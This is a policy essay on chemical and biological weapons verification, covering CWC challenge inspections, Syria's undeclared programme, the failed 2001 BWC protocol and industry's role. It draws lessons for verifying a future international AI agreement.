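Including the 12 hours' notice, a host that uses every delay has 120 hours before inspectors enter, the same notice as for a routine visit to a Schedule 3 plant. For up to the first 48 hours, no inspector is watching the gates. After that, inspectors can film the exits, take soil and air samples just outside the boundary and check outgoing vehicles. They may not search people or private cars, so someone could easily carry out a folder of documents, though removing a drum would be hard.

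Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. Managed access applies, and the host may also take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches. If it refuses full access to a room, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. No national of either state may serve on the team. The accuser may send an observer, and if the host refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their final report, which is due within 30 days and goes to every member. The Council then considers whether the accused broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to pay some of the cost.

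### Why nobody has asked for one

Diplomats often mention that an accused state could retaliate by demanding to inspect one of the accuser's military sites. The accuser's friends would struggle to find the 31 votes needed to stop it. This fear is real for the United States, Britain or France, which have many secret sites. It is less convincing for a small country with no secret sites, and even the large powers accepted each other's inspectors at missile bases under nuclear treaties.

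The fear of exposing intelligence is also only a partial explanation. A government doesn't have to hand over raw intelligence, but naming one building may be enough to alert the accused to an informant there. But Britain, France and the United States all published summaries of their intelligence on chemical attacks in Syria, so they were willing to take some risk.

The fear of finding nothing seems the strongest, because it applies to every accuser. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that a site holds banned weapons, and that inspectors would find proof half the time if it does. The chance that they come back with nothing is

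0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent

An empty report should lower the estimate only from 80 to 67 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.6). But the accused state would call the report an acquittal, and the accuser would have to defend itself against a charge of abuse. Each year without a challenge inspection also makes the first one a bigger event, with more to lose if it fails.

Challenge inspections are poorly suited to some suspicions. They need a site to inspect, and a poisoning may leave only a victim. Inspectors must also be able to travel safely, and in May 2014 armed men attacked a convoy of OPCW investigators in Syria. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018 killed about 43 people, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argued for using the procedure anyway, but no government did. By then the OPCW already had teams working on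 Syria with mandates that ran for years, and 84 hours at one site would have added little unless the accusing state knew exactly where to look.

Syria's case is evidence that the threat of a challenge inspection does not work on its own. After Syria joined the treaty, it could have faced one anywhere in the country, yet it kept weapons for another eleven years.

### Syria from 2013 to 2024

In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, an ally of President Bashar al-Assad, brokered a deal in which Syria would give up its chemical weapons. Syria acceded to the CWC on 14 September. On 27 September the OPCW's Council and the UN Security Council both ordered the weapons' destruction.

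Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014. According to the OPCW Director-General's monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), all the chemicals have since been destroyed, and the Secretariat has verified the destruction of all 27 facilities. Removing the chemicals during a war was a considerable achievement and left Assad's forces with fewer weapons, but the verification covered only what Syria had declared.

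Chemical attacks resumed within months, often with chlorine, which Syria did not have to declare if it held it for peaceful purposes. The OPCW and the UN ended up with four teams, each with a different question:

| Team | Began | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team | 2014 | Did Syria declare everything? | Raised 26 issues, of which 19 were still open in May 2026 |
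| Fact-Finding Mission | 2014 | Did somebody use a toxic chemical as a weapon? | Confirmed repeated use, but had no mandate to say by whom |
| OPCW–UN Joint Investigative Mechanism | 2015 | Who did it? | Blamed the government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two; ended in 2017 after Russia vetoed its renewal |
| Investigation and Identification Team | 2019 | Who did it, in cases the previous team had not reported on? | By January 2023, had blamed the Syrian air force for five attacks |

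The treaty did not specifically provide for the first two teams. Ahmet Üzümcü, the Director-General who set them up, argues in a foreword to Trapp and Tang (2021), *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, that they are consistent with the treaty's purpose. The last team exists because member states voted in June 2018 to let the Secretariat identify perpetrators in Syria, after the Russian veto left nobody to do so.

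The Joint Investigative Mechanism's best evidence about the sarin that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 came from Syria's own declaration. Chemists compared traces of the sarin with samples of the ingredients that Assad's government had surrendered in 2014, when it was pretending to disarm. The impurities matched closely enough for the investigators to conclude that the sarin had most likely come from the government's original stock.

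The political response was slow. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still held, declare the facilities where it had developed, made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, and settle the questions about its earlier declaration. Syria did none of this, and the Conference suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, seven years after the chlorine attacks began.

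### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities let the OPCW in. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of these other sites, and at least four looked as if Syria should have declared them. If that rate held for the rest, Syria would have left out about 20 sites, nearly as many as it declared. The estimate is rough, because the teams may have visited the most suspicious sites first and were still analysing what they had found.

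The evidence came mainly from samples, documents and interviews. Chemists sampled rotting, buried barrels, and OPCW laboratories found one chemical warfare agent in the samples from August 2025 and a different one in those from January 2026. Syrian officials handed over 34 sealed boxes of documents that January and three more in March, which held over 7,500 pages. The Secretariat's staff also held several rounds of interviews with people who had worked in the weapons programme.

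These findings led to more in May 2026, when a team visiting undeclared sites in the coastal and central areas found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, and thousands more pages of documents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) calls this the first such destruction since 2014.

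A routine inspection could hardly have uncovered any of this. Inspectors would not have had the addresses, and a factory's invoices for a year contain nothing about bombs in a military store. Former staff know which buildings mattered and what people called things in the files, so interviewing them can narrow a search that would otherwise have to cover a whole country.

The methods were not new in 2025, though. The Declaration Assessment Team had also taken samples, read documents and interviewed officials, and in over a decade it settled seven of 26 issues. The difference in 2025 was that the government wanted to cooperate. The team's earlier work still helped, because the Secretariat could start from 19 precise questions instead of a general suspicion.

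Syria has been hard to search even with a cooperative government. Security threats forced the OPCW's staff to leave for several weeks in spring 2026. Syrian authorities also opened an inquiry into how 75 undeclared cylinders had vanished from a site near Aleppo that they had already reported. In July, two months after the Secretariat listed 19 issues as open, the Council restored Syria's voting rights. The 2021 decision to suspend those rights had required Syria to resolve every open issue first, but in November 2025 the Conference let the Council decide based on any progress. The change was sensible because the old condition would have punished the new government for records that its predecessor had hidden.

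The documents may also be used in court. *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* (Abdulghany, 2026) urges Syrian prosecutors not to bring chemical weapons charges against a detainee unless they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A bomb in a bunker proves that the state broke the treaty, but it doesn't show who ordered an attack.

### Poisonings and battlefields

After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, Britain gave Russia about a day to explain how a Novichok had reached an English city. Russia denied responsibility and objected that Article IX allowed it ten days. Britain invited the OPCW to take samples in Salisbury, and more than 20 countries expelled about 150 Russian officials. Britain then called the special session that set up the team attributing chemical attacks in Syria. The session's decision also lets any member ask the Secretariat for help identifying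 who was behind a chemical attack on its own territory.

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight over Siberia in August 2020 and recovered in a Berlin hospital. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent related to the newly listed Novichoks. This time governments used Article IX, and in October 2021 Britain and 44 other members put formal questions to Russia through the Council. Russia replied within the deadline but gave no information, responding largely with questions of its own to the countries that had handled the samples. The Trench's *OPCW*, a summary of that year's Conference, reports that 55 states issued a joint statement there on the poisoning.

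In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, and it imposed sanctions. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that Russia's use of it had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations. The OPCW teams that reported tear gas in samples from the front had no mandate to say who had released it. In May 2025 the United States accused Sudan's government of using chemical weapons in 2024 and announced sanctions, without publishing its evidence. Sudan rejected the accusation and set up its own committee to investigate.

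In his *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* in October 2025, Fernando Arias, then Director-General of the OPCW, called the growing number of allegations a great concern. Several governments have responded to allegations by judging the cases themselves and imposing their own penalties. This is quick, but countries not allied with the accuser have to take the verdict on trust. Trapp and Tang therefore want the Director-General to commission a study of an attribution mechanism that would not be limited to one country. They also want the Council to review every member's compliance regularly, which would make questioning any one of them less insulting.

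### The halt in American money

The work in Syria depends on money that the OPCW may not get. In *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Koblentz (2026) warned in October that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, noted that the State Department itself credits the affected agencies with advancing American security.

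The missing contributions described earlier may force the OPCW to pause the destruction of munitions in Syria, as Deutsch reported. According to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026), Director-General Sabrina Dallafior said that planned operations would have to stop on 1 January unless the arrears arrived very soon. Other governments have helped, including Britain, which had committed £2.8 million by October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. But inspectors have still not visited most of the suspected sites, and the longer they wait, the more likely it is that documents will rot and cylinders will disappear.

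### An "IAEA for AI"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Several people, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested a similar agency for AI. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) tests the idea on three cases in which such agencies dealt with a state that was breaking the rules.

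In the early 2000s, whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in Iran. The IAEA inspected, found a violation and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to the 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018. The OPCW suspended Syria's rights, but Russia blocked stronger action at the Security Council. The United States accused Russia of chemical warfare in Ukraine, but no official OPCW investigation of Russia followed. Wasil concludes that these bodies are valuable for gathering evidence, that enforcement depends on the great powers, and that nobody should expect compliance to stay constant. An AI agreement would therefore have to gain time for safety research, perhaps a few decades, and could not be a permanent barrier.

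Two details need correcting. Wasil says that the OPCW can remove a member, but the treaty forbids this. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council when it failed to win re-election in November 2023, about six months before the American finding, so the finding was not the cause. Russia remains a member of the OPCW. Events since have strengthened the argument about Iran. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and European governments got UN sanctions restored that September.

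One fair reply is that Wasil's cases are failures of enforcement, and that the inspectors did their part. Without the OPCW, Russia would still have protected Assad, and the world would have had less evidence and over a thousand more tonnes of chemicals in a civil war. But an AI body that referred violations to the Security Council would face the same enforcement problem from its first day, because the United States and China, the two states most likely to be suspected of hidden AI work, each have a veto there.

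*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) avoids the problem by proposing a more limited agreement. The United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, and a joint secretariat would check chip records. The agreement would warn each side about what the other is doing while both continue developing AI. A state that receives a warning can respond by itself, without a court or the Security Council. If a breach did call for a penalty, the parties would already have agreed on one, starting with closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

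Daley concedes that an AI agreement is weakest when a state thinks it is ahead. If a small lead could become permanent, the leader would gain by hiding its progress and would have no reason to sign. Daley also expects verification to create opposition to the agreement. A state that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves doubt about its compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the Soviet Union offered three. No measurement could settle that difference, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

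So the IAEA and the OPCW are better models for collecting evidence than for acting on it. An AI agreement that copied them would need its own rules for how to respond to evidence of a violation, and the states would have to write those rules before anyone had broken the agreement.

### Inspections that need no accuser

An AI agreement could allow inspections without one state accusing another in two ways. Under the automatic trigger in the Uppsala study, inspectors would visit when monitoring data crossed an agreed threshold. Under a quota, each side would get a fixed number of visits a year and would not have to give a reason. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia used a quota of up to 18 visits a year. A quota produces no false alarms and offends no one, but it is unlikely to catch a single hidden project. If one of a country's 50 large data centres is breaking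 the rules, three random visits have a 6 percent chance of reaching it and seven have a 14 percent chance. The two methods would work better together, because the quota would keep visits routine and the monitoring data would help inspectors choose which sites to visit.

The treaty's timetable would also have to change. Adding up the maximum periods for notice, access, inspection and reporting gives

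12 hours + 108 hours + 84 hours + 30 days = 38.5 days

and the training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would take 33. The final report could appear after the developer had finished the model and copied it abroad. Daley makes the same point when arguing for monitoring during training and a rapid challenge process. Watching the gates would not help either, because a model can leave through a network cable or on a drive in somebody's pocket. The equivalent step would be to record all outgoing network traffic from the moment of notice.

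### Intelligence services and insiders

A data centre is harder to hide than a chemical workshop. One with 100,000 chips draws as much power as a small city and needs cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. National intelligence services would probably spot it before an international body did, but they can be wrong. In early 2003, UN inspectors found no banned weapons at Iraqi sites that American and British intelligence had pointed to. An international body should therefore accept governments' tips but check each one itself, and keep a record of whose tips turn out to be right.

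A person who works at a data center can report what its chips are computing, which satellites cannot show. A violation is more likely to be reported when more people are involved. If each person has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent for a project of 50 people (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) but only 18 percent for a project of ten. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is optimistic for a secret team whose leaders chose its members for loyalty. The chance will also fall if AI systems take over more of the research, since fewer people will know about the violation.

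People who report also need a safe way to do it. An outside evaluator is of little use if staff are afraid to speak to it. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, but if it alone decides what counts as a secret, it can treat a warning as a leak.

California's law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators like METR as recipients. An international agreement could name a body to which staff may always report, specify which subjects they may report on, and bind that body to secrecy as the OPCW binds its inspectors.

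The body would also need rules for its own dissenters. In 2019, leaked internal documents showed that an OPCW employee doubted that aircraft had dropped the gas cylinders found at Douma, and Russia cited the documents widely. An OPCW inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and the Director-General said they were not whistleblowers. The attribution team later examined and rejected their alternative explanation. The leak would have done less damage if the OPCW had published a reasoned answer to the doubts at the start.

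### What companies and scientists can still do

A government that cheats can order its own companies to file false reports, so industry's help has to come from abroad. Foreign suppliers can refuse orders, and their records can reveal what a state has bought, as they did with Iraq's growth media. But suppliers don't always help. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of sending chemicals to Syria without the required licences, years after Syria's programme had become world news. For AI, the equivalent suppliers are chip designers, makers of chip-manufacturing equipment and foreign cloud companies. Their influence is greatest before the sale, because a chip keeps working after its maker has cut off the buyer.

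Scientists can analyse any sample that leaves the country with a reliable custody record, such as a victim's blood, soil a witness carried over the border or a fragment of a shell. They must already have reference material to compare it with, which is why the chemical weapons ingredients Syria surrendered proved so useful three years later.

An AI inspectorate could prepare in the same way by keeping the codes that identify each declared model. If a copy of an undeclared model leaked, inspectors could show that it matched nothing on the list. Outside researchers could also test a model that a state had released to judge whether the declared computing power could plausibly have produced it. That would be weaker evidence than a chemical match, because a better training method can also produce an unexpectedly capable model.

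## Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

When a new government let the OPCW search Syria, the organisation had trained staff ready to send. Nobody has such staff for a suspected biological weapons programme, because the BWC has no inspectorate. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to create one, a supplementary agreement that would have provided for declarations, visits and investigators. The United States rejected the text on 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of negotiation.

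American drug companies often get the blame. They did oppose part of the draft, but they accepted more of it than their government did.

### From a study to a draft

Many governments saw little military use in germs when they negotiated the BWC, which helps to explain why they left out any means of checking compliance. After joining the treaty, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Part of it was inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

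By then the treaty's members had asked government experts to study whether anyone could verify compliance. The experts, known as VEREX, met from March 1992 to September 1993 and examined 21 possible measures, including satellite images, declarations, interviews and sampling. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful. A special conference in 1994 accepted their report and created an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate the protocol. The group started work in January 1995, and Tibor Tóth, a Hungarian diplomat, soon took charge of it. In March 2001 he proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages, which he hoped states would adopt that year.

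### What the draft required

Each state would have declared its biological defence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and some other sites that could serve peaceful or military purposes every year. Negotiators tried to word the forms so that nobody would have to reveal commercial or military secrets.

A new international staff would then have visited some of the declared sites. For a transparency visit, the staff would have picked a site at random and sent up to four people for two days, with two weeks' notice. They would have made a clarification visit when correspondence with a state had not settled a question about its declaration. The draft gave the visits the modest purpose of increasing confidence that declarations matched activities and encouraging states to submit complete declarations.

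A state with evidence of a breach could have asked for an investigation, including at an undeclared site. This resembled the CWC's challenge inspection, except that it could go ahead only if a council of member states voted for it. Negotiators called this a "green light". Under the CWC's "red light" rule, an inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, which takes 31 of its 41 members. If a council of the same size needed a three-quarters majority for a green light, 11 members could stop an investigation by voting no or abstaining. Industry favoured the green light.

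### What the drug companies accepted and refused

According to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* (Woollett 1998), members of the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA) developed over 90 percent of the world's new medicines. PhRMA supported a protocol in principle, but feared that its members would lose trade secrets, suffer damage to their reputations and face expensive new rules. It insisted that monitoring start from a presumption of innocence.

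Its position on each measure is clearest in a paper that PhRMA wrote in 2000 with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigned for a strong protocol. Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, set out where the two agreed and where they did not:

| Measure | PhRMA | FAS | US government, July 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
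| Yearly declarations | Supported | Supported | Wanted other ways to gather information |
| Transparency visits | Opposed | Essential | Rejected with the rest of the draft |
| Clarification visits | Opposed | Essential | Rejected with the rest of the draft |
| Investigations of suspected breaches | Supported | Supported | Some value, but not as drafted |

PhRMA, the Biotechnology Industry Organization and the Animal Health Institute jointly objected to clarification visits, which they called "low-threshold challenge inspections". Brown's *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of US Commerce Department slides, reproduces their statement. A clarification visit would have begun with a doubt about one company, and nobody would have needed to produce evidence or win a vote first. The associations preferred a system in which a company came under suspicion only after a formal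 accusation.

That position is coherent, but it would have led to very few visits. CWC members have never requested a challenge inspection, and an investigation that needed a vote in favour would have been even harder to get. Without the other visits, inspectors would have had little to do except read declarations.

The chemical industry had asked for wider inspections in 1991, but biotech companies could lose more from a single leak. A bulk chemical maker's secrets are spread across a large plant, and a rival who learned one of them would still have to build a plant. A biotech company may have most of its value in one strain of microbe that it has spent years improving, and a thief who got a trace of the culture could grow more of it. The US Congress warned in a November 1999 law that the loss of a single strain during a monitoring visit could cost billions of dollars. Regulators also already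 inspected drug plants for quality, and J. P. Robinson, a specialist on the treaties, argued that a plant under such regular inspection was a poor place to make weapons in secret. But those regulators worked for national governments and looked for contaminated medicine, so their reports would not have reassured a foreign government that suspected the state itself of making weapons.

### The visit to Pfizer

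The companies could also cite a bad experience. In January 1991 British and American officials visited four Soviet sites they suspected of weapons work, and their hosts kept them out of important areas. Soviet officials visited former American weapons sites that October. In September 1992 the three governments agreed to continue the visits and to include non-military sites.

In February 1994 a Russian team used this agreement to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The US government had built the plant during the Second World War to make anthrax weapons, and Pfizer had later used it to make antibiotics, so the Russians had reason to choose it. The visit, which the State Department arranged and handled badly, left US drug companies warier of foreign inspectors.

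Pfizer took the risk of a Russian visit so that American officials could get access to Russian sites. The Americans got little in return, because Russia again kept visitors out of suspicious areas in 1993 and 1994. The three governments had abandoned the process by 1996. The trial inspections for the chemical treaty went better, because a company and its own government were testing a draft rule together and could stop to discuss problems.

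### One trial, at a government site

The November 1999 law also called for trial visits and investigations at American industrial sites, during and after the negotiations. The trial that Brown describes took place at a government-owned facility, which had to give the visitors access while protecting confidential business information.

The organisers concluded that it was "almost impossible" to show that a site was free of illicit work, past or present. The visitors learned a limited amount of proprietary information. They also became more suspicious of areas their hosts closed to them, even when the hosts offered another way to answer their questions.

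The last finding is the most useful. Managed access depends on inspectors accepting a substitute for what they can't see. A chemical inspector who cannot look inside a reactor can still check invoices against stock. Visitors to a biological site have fewer numbers to check, so they can't verify the contents of a locked freezer in the same way. But the government drew broad conclusions from one visit to a government site, which is weak evidence about a private company with a secret strain to protect.

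The paper by Klotz and colleagues suggests that industry's fears were open to negotiation. FAS and PhRMA agreed on five requests for the American law that would put the protocol into effect:

1. The protocol and the law should define managed access clearly.
2. At private sites, the site manager should decide what visitors may see, because the manager knows what is secret.
3. Companies should help to prepare the declarations about their sites and approve them before the government sends them abroad.
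4. Industry should help to set the criteria for inspectors and comment on the candidates.
5. Everyone on a visit should sign a confidentiality agreement based on ordinary commercial ones.

The second request is the boldest, since it gives the decision to a person with an interest in refusing access. To limit the damage, the paper keeps the duty to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the visitors in another way. The paper, co-written by employees of Merck and Glaxo Wellcome, predicts that such a law would bring further industry support. It also recommends that Congress write the law before the United States ratifies the protocol, so that companies know the terms in advance. Less than a year later, the effort to agree on a protocol had failed.

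### Did industry kill it?

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that the draft would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. He told reporters that day that it was "incorrect" that drug company lobbying had decided the matter, according to the US government transcript *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001). He said all the government's agencies had assessed the draft and found that it would not meet American security aims at an acceptable cost.

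An official would be expected to deny that lobbyists had made the decision, so his denial is weak evidence. There is also evidence that industry influenced the decision. The associations lobbied against visits for years, and Mahley's reasons included protecting trade secrets. Industry's demands for managed access also helped to weaken the inspections in the draft, and that weakness then became an argument for rejecting the draft.

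But industry's objections do not explain the government's decision. The companies opposed visits but accepted declarations and investigations. A government acting on their behalf could have proposed a protocol without visits, or worked on the compromise that PhRMA and FAS had begun. Mahley said instead that the United States had looked for a way to fix the text and found none.

The Pentagon and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also had objections. In September 2001, six weeks after the rejection, the New York Times reported on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small germ factory from equipment bought on the open market, to see whether a terrorist could do so unnoticed, and had produced harmless microbes in it. The Pentagon was also planning to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian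 scientists had made. Officials described all three projects as defensive, and the BWC allows defensive work, but other governments might have disagreed. The protocol would have required states to declare their defence programmes and open some of the sites to visitors.

Most of the responsibility therefore belongs to the government. Any industry will try to limit the rules it has to follow, and it is the government's job to weigh that against the national interest. The State Department had also helped create the industry's hostility by the way it handled the Pfizer visit. During the chemical negotiations, American officials had met company executives regularly and held trials at commercial plants before the text was final, but they never did the same for biology.

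Mahley said that other governments had misjudged the Americans too. The United States had stated its essential conditions since 1995, he said, but some countries had ignored them because they believed it would give way at the end.

The group worked by consensus, so a single country could stop it. That December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the treaty's five-yearly review conference adjourned for a year. CBW Events (2025), in which the analyst Richard Guthrie reports on the treaty's meetings, notes that without that proposal the talks could have continued, as several delegates wanted. But a protocol without the United States would have left out the world's largest biotech industry, and that industry's competitors would have been reluctant to open their plants to inspectors who could not visit American ones.

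### Could the protocol have worked?

American officials argued that the draft copied the CWC in a field where the CWC's methods fail. Inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites count material. Microbes multiply, so the amount that a site declared last month says little about what it has today. Brown's slides give the weight of one *E. coli* bacterium, a common laboratory species, as about a picogram (a trillionth of a gram) and the time it takes to divide as 15 minutes. With unlimited food and space, one cell would become a kilogram after about 50 doublings:

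10⁻¹² g × 2⁵⁰ ≈ 1,100 g, after 50 × 15 minutes = 12.5 hours

Real cultures run out of food long before that, but a tiny sample can still grow into a large stock. An inspector who finds 1.5 tonnes of a chemical missing has useful evidence, but a biologist can start a new culture with a thousandth of a gram taken from a freezer. A cheat can also destroy the evidence by sterilising a tank, as honest companies do between batches. The Pentagon's small germ factory also supports the critics, since it showed how little a secret programme would need to buy.

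Supporters of the protocol replied that the visits were meant to make cheating harder, not to prove a site innocent. A government that wanted to make weapons at a declared vaccine plant would have had to prepare a cover story that could survive random visits by specialists, train the staff to tell it, and keep matching records. It could move the work to a hidden site instead, but it would then have to build one and would lose the excuse that a vaccine plant provides. The supporters also pointed out that the United States had pressed for several of the limits that weakened the visits. Klotz's co-authors from FAS considered the visits essential for these reasons.

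The critics were right about detection, since four people would have been very unlikely to find a weapons programme in two days. They were less convincing in treating this as a special defect of the biological draft, because routine chemical inspections have not publicly exposed a weapons programme either. The draft's most valuable part was probably its investigators, who would have been trained, equipped and legally entitled to go to a suspected site if the council agreed. Mahley himself saw some value in investigations. When a reporter asked whether having no protocol was better than having one, he said he didn't know and was sure only about this one.

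### The yearly reports

Members still exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, which they agreed on in 1986. The current forms date from 2011 and cover high-security laboratories and defence programmes, unusual outbreaks, publications, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. Reports on the previous year are due by 15 April.

More states submit confidence-building reports than they used to. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, about 60 percent of the members. According to the treaty's secretariat, the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), 108 of 189 members had reported by 12 September 2025. Some of the increase may come from an online platform the unit introduced in 2024, and from Japan's suggestion that states file the forms they can complete and add the others later.

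The reports are not detailed enough to be good evidence of compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that few people analyse the reports and that many states restrict access to theirs. The Soviet Union took part from the first year, 1987, while its Biopreparat programme was working on weapons. The reports are most useful to the governments that write them, because officials in the health, farming and defence ministries have to find out what the other ministries are doing.

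The Implementation Support Unit has only four staff, who also organise the meetings and run the databases.

### What industry and scientists have done without a treaty

In 2004 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban*, a set of inspection plans by scientists from American drug and biotech companies. The scientists thought inspections could be worthwhile if specialists designed them, and they wanted the government to test the plans in the field. Their work weakens the claim that the whole industry considered biological inspection hopeless. It had little effect on policy because the US government had stopped negotiating about inspections.

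Companies that make DNA to order have gone further by checking orders themselves. Customers send a genetic sequence over the internet and receive the DNA by post, so someone could try to order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members compare each order with databases of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 percent of the world's capacity.

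The arrangement resembles the "know your customer" checks in the chemical trade, but has the advantage that software can examine the product itself. As is usual with voluntary schemes, a careful company bears the cost and may lose orders to a careless one. Its members can also make mistakes. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled test orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening software failed to recognise them. The software's makers improved it before the team published, and the new versions caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

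In 2024 the United States decided to require recipients of its research grants to buy from suppliers that screen, then ordered a revision of the policy in May 2025. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening compulsory in the European Union. No international body tests whether the companies screen properly, though the MIT exercise shows that an outsider can test them cheaply by placing orders.

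### Where the talks stand in December 2026

In 2022, after 21 years, members put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group has struggled. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting could not adopt its programme of work (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2025). In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), the Russian delegation described the group's discussion of its report as only a "first reading". The chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, rejected that description.

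The August session went better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text by the time it ended. That figure overstates the progress, because the agreement is provisional and lapses if states fail to adopt the whole report. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Russia and Iran have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that states are also deeply divided over export controls. Some want easier access to technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

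The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group by video that the treaty had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). The group's report is meant to go to the treaty's review conference in 2027.

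Even if states adopted the current proposals in full, the treaty would not have inspectors soon. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), in the version the chair circulated that October, would have states set up a second working group to develop verification measures. That group would consider visits, compulsory declarations, investigations and a possible new organisation. It would decide by consensus, and its report would be due at the following review conference, in 2032. The draft encourages states to hold voluntary trials of verification measures with industry in the meantime, which American officials mostly failed to do in the 1990s.

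A scientific advisory body is closer to being set up. Every member could nominate one expert to a large review group, which would write a yearly survey of topics assigned by states. A committee of 25, serving as individuals, would turn the survey into findings and recommendations. Both bodies would record minority views. The committee's size and the three-year terms for most experts resemble those of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, but governments would have more control. The review conference would appoint the committee, whereas the OPCW's director-general appoints its board. The conference would also choose the broad themes by consensus, and a temporary group could start only if no state objected. Any government could therefore keep a subject from the scientists without giving a reason.

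Guthrie reports that some delegates have begun to discuss using the Geneva Protocol instead if the talks fail. Investigations of alleged attacks would fit within the protocol, but checks on production would not.

### Where AI resembles biology

Training a frontier model looks more like the chemical case, because inspectors can count chips and measure power. Once trained, a model can be copied as easily as a microbe multiplies, so, as in the biological case, an inspectorate that relied on counting would miss what happens after training.

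AI developers also have trade secrets like a biotech company's. A model's file is worth as much to its developer as a prized strain is to a drug company, and a visiting engineer could read a page of notes and remember a good training technique. Like PhRMA, developers would therefore probably support declarations and investigations of serious accusations but resist routine visits. If governments accepted that position, they should expect very few visits.

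Defence work is the third resemblance and may matter most. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Inspectors looking only for a dangerous training run at such a company might still come across military projects, because its military and commercial work may share staff, models and data centres. Commercial chemical plants seldom raised this problem, yet concern for military sites still led the American government to narrow the chemical industry's 1991 proposal. The biological case suggests that the strongest resistance could come from defence and intelligence agencies, which do not have to explain themselves in public, while companies attract the criticism.

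Companies could reduce this problem by running military work in separate data centres, which inspectors would check only for total computing power. Alternatively, inspectors could rely on confidential computing, with the states agreeing on the questions in advance. Either approach would need the agencies' consent before drafting began, because their objections prevailed in 2001 after six and a half years of work.

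### Early visits to AI developers

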